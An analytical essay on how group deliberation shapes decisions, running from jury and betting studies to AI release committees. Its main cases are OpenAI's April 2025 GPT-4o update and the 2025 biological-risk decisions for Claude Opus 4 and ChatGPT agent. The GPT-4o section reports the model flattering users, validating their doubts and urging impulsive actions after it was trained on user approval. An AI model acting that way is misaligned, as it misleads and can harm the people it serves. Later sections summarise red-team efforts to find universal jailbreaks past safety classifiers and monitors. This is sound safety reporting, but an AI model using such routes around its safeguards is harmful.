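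One explanation is that courtroom rules make acquittal easier to argue for. A juror who wants to acquit only has to raise a reasonable doubt, while one who wants to convict has to answer every doubt. MacCoun tested this with 321 students, most of whom deliberated in groups of four about a fictional car theft. He gave some the usual instruction to convict only if they were sure beyond a reasonable doubt, and others the weaker standard used in civil trials, where the side with more of the evidence in its favour wins. Overall, 52.6% of the students would have convicted before deliberating.

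The weaker standard made individual students more willing to convict, but the results didn't support the idea that the strict standard causes the tilt toward acquittal in discussion. If it did, the tilt should have disappeared under the weaker standard. Similarly, a rule such as "release only if the company can show the model is safe" might change where a release committee's members start without tilting their discussion toward caution.

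MacCoun also varied how attractive the defendant looked in photographs. This had no detectable effect on jurors' views before they deliberated, yet the groups were significantly less likely to convict an attractive defendant. Earlier work had suggested that discussion weakens irrelevant influences by adding relevant facts. Here discussion seems to have strengthened one, so polling members individually before they deliberate may not reveal a bias that later affects their joint decision.

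Civil juries shift the other way when they set punitive damages, the money a defendant must pay as punishment on top of any compensation. The main evidence comes from 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who served on 509 mock juries of about six people each. Each juror recorded an individual judgement before the jury deliberated to reach a verdict.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) report in *Deliberating about Dollars* that when juries rated how severe the punishment should be on a bounded numerical scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary polarization. When the juries had to name a sum of money, the group's figure was systematically higher than the median figure its members had named beforehand. They call this a "severity shift".

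They attribute it to a *rhetorical advantage*, which they call "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. It may be easier to argue for sending a message to a company that has hurt someone than to argue for leniency.

In the simple sum from persuasive arguments theory, such an advantage can overcome a group's initial lean. Suppose a jury that leans toward a small award has three new arguments for a lower award, each with a weight of 1, and two for a higher award. If all the arguments were equally strong, the jury would move one point down. But if each argument for a higher award has a weight of 2, it moves one point up. With the same weights, a jury that leans toward a large award and has three arguments for a higher award and two for a lower one moves four points up, so both juries shift toward severity.

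The evidence for this is less clear than the arithmetic. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, an earlier paper on the same juries, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman reported that deliberation made large awards much larger and small awards smaller. That is closer to polarization than to a universal upward shift. They also note that awards cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so increases could be much bigger than decreases even if the arguments on each side were equally persuasive. Exxon, which has an interest in punitive damages, supported the research, though the authors say the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

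The choice of the median as a baseline matters too. Suppose six jurors would award $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $150,000, but the average is $975,000. Measured against the median, a jury that settled on the average would appear to have become much more severe, even if nobody had made a persuasive argument.

Averaging can't explain all the verdicts, however. Schkade and colleagues reported that in 21% of cases, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest individual judgement before deliberation. An average only gets that high if all the jurors already agree. Unequal influence could explain verdicts that matched the highest juror's figure, but any that exceeded it would need another cause, such as new arguments.

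The form of the question also matters. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 899 people in Austin, Texas, assessed 28 personal injury cases. They largely agreed when they rated each case from 0 to 6 for outrageousness or for how much they wanted to punish the defendant. But when they chose a sum of money, the median from one group of twelve was a poor guide to the median from another. The researchers attributed this to people having no reference point for converting their indignation into dollars. In the Phoenix juries, deliberation made dollar awards even more erratic.

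Verdicts also depend on how a court words the question. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and simulated juries that deliberated, and found that the definitions of key legal terms and the verdicts available to jurors consistently affected decisions.

### Betting on one question while discussing another

A court tells jurors what to decide, but people in an ordinary meeting can drift from the question they have to answer to an easier, related one. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, argue that this drift explains a puzzling result from their experiment on American football betting.

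The researchers recruited fans online and accepted only those who scored at least 80% on a test of football knowledge. Each fan chose a team in an upcoming game and bet between $0 and $7 of a bonus that would go to charity. They bet against the *point spread*, the margin by which bookmakers expect the stronger team to win. If the Seahawks are favourites by 8 points, a bet on them succeeds only if they win by more than 8. A bet on the underdog succeeds if the underdog wins the game or loses by less than 8. The spread is supposed to make both bets equally likely to succeed.

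The experimenters then formed groups of three who had all chosen the same team but bet different amounts. The groups discussed the game by text for 20 to 30 minutes, and then members could change their bets but not their team. In the 160 groups that agreed on a final bet, groups backing the favourite raised their average bet by $1.44. Groups backing the underdog raised theirs by $0.19, which could have been due to chance.

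Neither persuasive arguments theory nor social comparison predicts this difference. Gabbay and colleagues propose a different explanation, which *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019) calls *frame-induced polarization*. The "frame" is the aspect of a choice that a discussion centres on.

The account begins with the relationship between confidence and bets. Let $p$ be the chance that a bet succeeds and $\alpha$ the bettor's dislike of risk. Under a standard approximation, the best amount to bet is

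$$w = \frac{2p-1}{8\alpha\,p(1-p)}$$

Someone who thinks the chance $p$ is 50% bets nothing. As $p$ rises, each extra percentage point justifies a bigger increase in the bet, so two people who bet large but different amounts may have nearly the same confidence.

Next, the group replaces the awkward question of whether a team will beat the spread with an easier one that fans discuss all the time, which is who will win. Gabbay and colleagues expected this substitution partly because Simmons and Nelson had found in 2006 that people's sense of who will win guides their bets against the spread and biases them toward favourites.

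The table applies the formulas from Gabbay and colleagues to an 8-point spread, with $\alpha$ set to 0.067, the value they use to draw their curve.

| Bet | Chance that the bet succeeds | Chance that the favourite wins the game, according to someone backing the favourite | Chance that the favourite wins the game, according to someone backing the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
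| $3 | 68% | 86% | 57% |
| $7 | 80% | 93% | 41% |

Three people who back the favourite might bet $0, $3 and $7. The $3 bet is closer to $0 than to $7. But when they discuss who will win, the $3 bettor's estimate of the favourite's chance is 13 percentage points from the $0 bettor's and only 7 from the $7 bettor's, so the two who bet more find that they almost agree.

They then form a majority. In the simplest version of the model, they settle halfway between their bets, at $5, and the third member goes along with them. The three members' bets averaged $3.33 at the start, so the group's bet has risen by $1.67.

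The three people backing the underdog agree about the bet, but two of them expect the favourite to win and one expects the underdog to. The $3 bettor is roughly 16 points from each of the others and could form a majority with either of them, depending on small accidents in the conversation. Some groups shift up and others shift down, and over many groups the shifts roughly cancel out.

Gabbay calls a frame "proper" if its neutral point matches the neutral point of the choice, and "improper" if it doesn't. A 50% chance of beating the spread corresponds to a bet of zero, so that frame is proper. A 50% chance of the favourite winning the game already implies a bet on the underdog, since the bookmakers expect the favourite to win by 8. This mismatch divides the underdog's backers. Under the proper frame, both sides should become more extreme.

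Two other results fit the account. Groups backing the favourite raised their bets by $1.82 when members initially disagreed a lot and by $0.92 when they disagreed less. Bets rose by $2.10 when everyone could talk to everyone and by $1.07 when the lowest and highest bettors could communicate only with the member in the middle. The model predicts the smaller rise because the middle bettor in such a chain sends more messages and has more weight in the majority's compromise.

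The evidence that the closest pair forms a majority is weaker than the evidence for the difference between favourites and underdogs. Gabbay and colleagues rejected five rival models, but they used a stricter cutoff than usual. They rejected a model if, assuming it was true, data at least as far from its predictions would occur less than 20% of the time. That probability was 9% for one rival, in which people have more influence the surer they are about who will win the game, so the common 5% cutoff would not have ruled it out. That model also assumes that people rely on the easier question, but it doesn't require the closest pair to form a majority.

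A rhetorical advantage might also explain the result. If a group discusses who will win, most facts about which team is better will support the favourite, even when everyone in the group has bet on the underdog. Persuasive arguments theory could then explain why the underdog's backers didn't raise their bets, since they kept hearing arguments for the favourite. Gabbay and colleagues point out that a rhetorical advantage works even between two people, while their theory depends on which majority forms. An experiment with pairs of bettors would therefore help to separate the two explanations.

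### When a release committee discusses a threshold

A release committee might spend most of its meeting on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, rather than on whether to release it, because the company's rules define the threshold and the tests provide direct evidence about it. The betting experiment suggests that this could affect the decision, but that is an inference, since no published experiment has tested it on a release committee.

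Gabbay and colleagues expect people to substitute a question that is easier to think about for a harder one when both depend on the same quantity but have different cutoffs. For the bettors, that quantity was the margin of victory. For a release committee, it could be how much the model would help an attacker.

Imagine scoring this from 0 to 100, with the company's threshold at 60. Suppose the safeguards are weak, so the members think it would be unwise to release any model above 40. Three members who put the model at 45, 55 and 70 all want to delay. But if the chair asks whether the model has crossed the threshold, two say no and one says yes. They spend the meeting disagreeing, and every argument that the model is below 60 sounds like an argument for release. Three members who put the model at 10, 20 and 35 would all say that it is below the threshold and all favor release. The theory predicts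 that discussion will push this second committee further toward release and have little systematic effect on the first.

With strong safeguards, the effect reverses. Suppose the members would now accept release up to 80. Three members who put the model at 50, 65 and 75 all favour release, but disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. Three who put it at 85, 90 and 95 all favour delay and agree that it has. Discussing the threshold should therefore strengthen the second group's preference for delay. So a focus on thresholds can favour either release or delay, depending on whether the level at which members would refuse release is below or above the threshold.

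The comparison has three weak points. First, a bet can be any amount from $0 to $7, but a committee may face a yes-or-no decision, so the theory applies more naturally to questions such as how many people should get access or how long a delay should last. Second, Gabbay's condition concerns a single quantity, but a release decision also depends on benefits, competitors and the quality of the safeguards. Third, if a company's rules make release depend only on the threshold, members are right to discuss it.

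It is also unclear whether either side of a release decision is easier to argue. Someone arguing for delay can describe a catastrophe of almost any size, while someone arguing for release can point to waiting customers and a rival's similar model. Red-team results might help either side, depending partly on how the team words them. A company could test this by describing a fictional model to staff, assigning them at random to argue for release or for delay, and recording which side changes more minds.

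To test the effect of the threshold question itself, a researcher would need to record each member's private position before and after the meeting, on a graded scale such as how widely to release the model. The researcher would also need to ask members how dangerous they thought the model was and what level of danger would make them refuse to release it. A transcript would show how much of the discussion was about the threshold. Comparing the shifts would require enough committees on each side, and one company's real decisions are unlikely to provide them.

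Mock committees could help distinguish frame-induced polarization from one side having better arguments. Experienced staff could discuss past or invented cases in small groups, half starting from "Has this model crossed the threshold?" and half from "Should we release it, and to whom?" If frame-induced polarization is the cause, the first question should make committees on only one side more extreme, and that side should switch when the safeguards change from weak to strong. If one side simply has better arguments, committees on both sides should move toward it whichever question comes first.

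## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies don't publish transcripts of their release discussions, but OpenAI has described one decision in unusual detail because it reversed the decision within days and later called it wrong. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them. One person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, recounts this exchange and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

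AI researchers call this eagerness to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, that besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

### From test version to rollback

OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes separately, combining them, and evaluating the result. This one combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a *reward signal*, a score the model is trained to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

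According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users are given different versions. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI then sent HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what it calls a "vibe check". Members of the team talk with a model at length to see how it comes across. They thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

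OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday, April 24, and finishing on Friday. Complaints came right away, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

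The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. It restored a version from late March, called GG, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, confirms that the restored model was still sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

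Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases provide little evidence about HH itself, which was available for only a few days. People also dispute how far ChatGPT caused them.

### What the deciders had in front of them

The two accounts together give a fairly full list of the evidence. The offline evaluations in the table below are tests on a fixed set of prompts, without live users.

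| Evidence | Result for HH | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of ability, chat and personality | Generally good | Not reliably, since none of them tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | Probably not, since they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test: preferences | Users preferred its responses | No, since people may prefer flattery |
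| A/B test: daily use | Users were more likely to return | No, since flattery may bring people back |
| Hands-on testing by experts | It "felt" slightly off | Yes, but without a measurement |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not part of the release process. OpenAI red-teams frontier models and risky new products, but it doesn't state whether it red-teamed this update.

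Accounts differ on how specific the objection was. OpenAI says that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but recorded something vaguer in the test results. In that case, the most important argument against release never reached the people deciding. If they did read the channel, they saw the argument and found it too weak.

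Neither account identifies these people. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but he may not have made the final decision. Neither account mentions OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and it isn't clear that anything like a committee met.

Four results supported release and one counted against it, but the four were not independent. The figures for preference and daily use came from the same A/B test, and a model that pleases people would do well on both. OpenAI had also trained the update on users' approval, so the A/B test partly checked whether that training had worked.

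A good A/B result could have been a reason for suspicion. Suppose that one update in ten is noticeably sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of ordinary ones. A win then raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to about 14%. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of ordinary ones, independently of the A/B result. Their unease raises the probability to 33%. These percentages are invented, but a win raises the probability of sycophancy whenever flattery helps a model win. A good A/B result therefore can't reassure anyone that the model isn't flattering people, however many users take part.

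### The case for releasing it

The deciders didn't know how the weekend would go, and the decision to release HH had a reasonable defence at the time.

The A/B test was the only evidence that came from users, the people ChatGPT is for. The expert testers were a small group of employees whose work, OpenAI says, involves "an element of judgment and taste". They had shaped the previous personality, so they might have disliked any change to it. If OpenAI's account is accurate, they also hadn't identified a danger that anyone could investigate. If a company held back every update that made someone uneasy, it might release very few, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year.

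The calculation above depends heavily on the testers' track record. If they feel uneasy about 50% of ordinary updates rather than 20%, their unease raises the probability of sycophancy only from 14% to about 17%. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had objected to updates that turned out fine.

The company could also undo the release, and did so within days. Limited tests can miss subtle changes in tone, and OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it find them.

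This last argument is weaker than it looks, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo the advice it has already given people about their health or their marriages. A trial with a few thousand volunteers could also have shown the same thing without exposing every user. And rather than release HH that week or abandon it, the deciders could have given the testers another week to describe what felt wrong and collect examples. The defence works fairly well against the view that the update should have been cancelled, but much less well against the view that it should have been delayed. It also depends on the testers' complaint having been vague, and the accounts conflict on that.

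### Why the objection lost

A supporter of persuasive arguments theory would begin with what was new to the people deciding. The general worry about sycophancy wasn't new. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and, as Fortune pointed out at the time, OpenAI had already instructed the assistant not to flatter people in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to the theory, repeating this worry would have persuaded nobody. But the testers' reaction to HH and the results of the A/B test were new. Both sides had new arguments, so novelty alone can't explain the outcome.

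Vinokur and Burnstein's 1978 finding comes closer to explaining the release decision. In their studies, novel arguments were persuasive when people also judged them valid, and a feeling reported without examples or numbers is easy to doubt.

The number of arguments on each side doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI didn't decide by adding up results. Some of its safety evaluations were "blocking", so a single argument based on a bad result in one of them could have stopped the launch, however good the other results were.

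This suggests that the form of the objection mattered more than the fact that it stood alone. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good results on other tests. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, drew the same conclusion from the post-mortem. He called the company's decision to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks the "biggest miss".

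Yet a sycophancy score might not have been enough to block the release. OpenAI measured hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) and deception before launches, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release. The objection needed both a measurement and a rule for how the result would affect the launch.

There is better support for the idea that commercial interest shaped the evidence long before the deciders saw it than for the idea that it made them readier to believe good news about a popular model. Turley told the New York Times that when OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, some colleagues found this controversial and asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. Nobody had given the same priority to a test for flattery, although staff had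 raised the issue. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some employees had warned that overusing user feedback in training could make the model unsafe. Training on user feedback also produced what one person who worked on GPT-4o called a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

OpenAI rejects the suggestion that popularity and usefulness conflict. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a sensible inference for most software, and someone at OpenAI could have sincerely believed it while deciding on HH.

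The most plausible explanation combines commercial interest with the form of the evidence. Commercial interest helps to explain why OpenAI had a figure for returning users but none for flattery. Once the evidence took that form, the testers' objection could not stop the launch under OpenAI's process, and the people deciding didn't need to be greedy to approve it.

Much of this remains inference. Nobody has published what the deciders thought before and after they heard the evidence, so the choice shift can't be calculated, and the case can't confirm or refute persuasive arguments theory. The size of HH's advantage in the A/B test isn't public, nor is whether anyone argued for delay when the decision was made. Legal proceedings may reveal some of this information. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that in June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed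 OpenAI for records, including those on how it keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company that October.

### What OpenAI changed

The shorter post-mortem blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The longer one, on May 2, 2025, disclosed their objection and announced changes to the release process:

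- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block it.
- It would block launches on the basis of rough measurements or qualitative concerns, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
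- For some updates, it would first invite volunteers to try an "alpha" version and comment on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports results from sycophancy evaluations. On conversations that resemble real ones, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so some of that improvement may come from the model learning to score well on this kind of test. The measurements on real traffic are more convincing. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

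The card's section on sycophancy is evidence that OpenAI now measures the problem. It doesn't specify a score that would have stopped the launch, so it isn't evidence that a bad score can block a release.

A new test can also help the case for release. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and announced that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy" (quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum). In April, the people who wanted a friendlier model had no such result to cite. A good test is an improvement because it can separate warmth from flattery, but a test that misses some kinds of flattery makes an unwarranted release easier to defend.

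OpenAI extended the testing to mental health. In October 2025 it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* describes new evaluation sets. *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from 2026, still includes mental health among its safety evaluations.

There is much less evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches over qualitative concerns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing seven months after the update, describe no launch that OpenAI had held back for this reason. That is only weak evidence that there were none, since a company has little reason to announce that it has postponed a launch. The Journal article on Low's blog reports that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to make it better. Those employees may have been worried about its abilities or speed rather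 than its behaviour, so this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is a better test of whether a sycophancy measurement would have been enough in April. When OpenAI tried to retire the model at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a sycophancy score for GPT-4o that was almost three times as high as its replacement's. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. In late January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. According to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that this was partly because the company found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Offering a model to adults who ask for it is a smaller step than making it the default for hundreds of millions of people. But in August the objection to GPT-4o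 was specific, public and backed by a measurement, and user demand still outweighed it.

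## Red-team findings and the biological-risk decisions of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4o even though a few testers were uneasy about it. Outside experts' impressions had more influence on Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer.

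Both companies used red teams to test how much their models could help an attacker and how well the safeguards would hold. The findings about the models' abilities were alarming enough to justify stronger safeguards, and so favoured caution. The tests of the safeguards favoured release, because the companies could report that they had fixed most of the failures the red teams found.

### Claude Opus 4

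Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the requirement also covered any model that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Anyone who wanted to keep the ordinary protections therefore had to show that the model was far enough below it.

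The most direct evidence came from a trial described in the model's system card, the document about tests and risks that Anthropic published with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, giving people without Claude an average score of 25% and people with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

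The result was below the 2.8-times increase that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment was reasonable for such a small trial. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the ratio could be as low as 50/38, or 1.3, and as high as 76/12, or 6.3. Combining the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, but even a much narrower range would include 2.8.

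Anthropic tested a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time.

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1, done by the model alone | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2, done by the model alone | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
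| Knowledge of biological weapons | Matching experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |

The test scores alone did not determine either decision, so the people deciding had to weigh the results against each other, along with the red team's opinion. Claude Opus 4 got the stronger protections even though it was within the limit in the planning trial. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, which called for more evaluation under Anthropic's own scheme, but it kept the ordinary protections.

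That red team consisted of Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience, who questioned the models over three days. Anthropic asked them to judge in writing whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside red-teamers found Claude Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

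The red team's findings may only have confirmed a decision that Anthropic had largely made already. After launching the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start learning how to improve them.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations with Claude and block information that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also began paying outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a way around the classifiers, and introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

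Anthropic tested the classifiers by having red-teamers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field rather than just one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

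Both results concern earlier classifiers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the smaller ones it deployed might be weaker. Tests of the newer system found "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had effective remedies for all of them.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could give novices the kind of help that defines its "High" threshold for biology. OpenAI still treated the model as High, as its Safety Advisory Group had recommended. It reasoned that earlier models were already very close to the threshold, and that several seemingly minor improvements could together push a model past it.

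The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert.

Outside experts were more worried than these scores suggest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard questions that required extensive literature searches. The model answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the test could reveal an improvement but was a poor measure of overall ability. Two virologists then spent about ten hours red-teaming the model and found that its handling of long, complex requests offered a clearer path to harm. Seven other experts noted that its mistakes could still delay a moderately experienced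 attacker by months.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added an automated monitor that checks every conversation in two stages. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with a biological threat. Three groups of testers tried to get around these protections.

| Testers | Effort | Findings | Outcome before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk limits | OpenAI fixed each one or judged the content allowed |
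| FAR.AI, a safety research group | 40 hours | 3 partial vulnerabilities | FAR.AI judged the system more resistant than comparable ones |
| UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds | 7 universal attacks | OpenAI fixed all seven, with further testing to follow |

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released the model. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that this was the first time OpenAI had defended a release by arguing that its safeguards worked, rather than only that the model lacked dangerous abilities. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. In August, OpenAI also classified the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High.

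### Why red-team findings might favour caution

A red team looks for failures, so its report is mostly a list of them. In the simple sum from persuasive arguments theory, every failure that a committee member hadn't heard about counts as a new argument against release. Thousands of uneventful conversations add nothing, because nobody writes them up. OpenAI partly corrected for this by also collecting cases where the model was too cautious, which made up 25 of the 179 submissions.

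The rule that a company must rule out danger probably matters more than the length of the list. Anthropic applied this rule as a judgement rather than a formula, but a formula shows how it turns doubt into restriction. Let $\hat u$ be the increase measured in a trial, $s$ its standard error and $T$ the highest acceptable increase. A company that wants to be 95% confident that the true increase is below the limit can keep its ordinary safeguards only if

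$$\hat u + 1.64\,s < T$$

Suppose the limit is 2.8 and a trial measures an increase of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Then $\hat u + 1.64\,s$ is about 3.3, which exceeds the limit, so the company must add safeguards. If the rule instead required proof that the model was dangerous, the same trial would lead the company to add none, because $\hat u - 1.64\,s$ is about 1.7, which is below the limit.

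If the measured increase stayed the same, the company would have to reduce the standard error to about 0.18 to keep the ordinary safeguards, which would take roughly seven and a half times as many participants. This gives people who want a quick release a reason to pay for better tests, which seems like a good incentive.

Anthropic's rule also gives weight to findings that are hard to measure. If a red-teamer finds that a model is qualitatively different, danger becomes harder to rule out even without a measurement, whereas at OpenAI in April a feeling that something was off had no clear consequence.

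Both companies had doubts but released their models with added safeguards that they had already been developing. This required much less sacrifice than withholding the models would have. A company may find it harder to act on doubt when the next level of protection is expensive or unfinished.

Anthropic's more recent decisions suggest that uncertainty doesn't always lead to the stricter classification. It now has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It updated CB-2 that summer, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.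 MCNAIR, an outside group, published a review of the evidence for that conclusion.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, and invited organisations to apply for the less restricted Mythos version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If the company had applied its 2025 rule to CB-2, the uncertainty it admitted in June and September might have triggered the next level.

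### Why they might favour release

By the time a committee meets, engineers have usually fixed what the red team found. A member who hears at the same time that testers discovered seven universal attacks and that OpenAI fixed all seven could easily be reassured.

How reassuring it should be depends on how many flaws remain, which the number of fixes doesn't reveal. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, estimating how many animals live in a forest from how often they catch the same ones twice. If two red teams work independently and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

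$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8. If they have 4 in common, the estimate is 20 flaws, of which the teams have found 14. If they have only 1 in common, the estimate is 80, of which they have found 17. In both cases the company can truthfully report that it fixed every flaw the teams found, but in the second case about 63 flaws remain. The method assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, so it will usually miss some of the obscure ones. OpenAI published what each group of testers found, but not how much their findings overlapped.

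Committees can also mistake a failure to find an effect for evidence that there is none. OpenAI had people without a biology background take two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the model and 36.9% with it.

OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and concluded correctly that there probably wasn't one. The study's margins of error still allow a moderate effect. On the first topic, they run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. But later in the system card, OpenAI wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", and gave this as a reason to consider one of the remaining risks low. Someone who read only that passage would think the study had shown more than it did.

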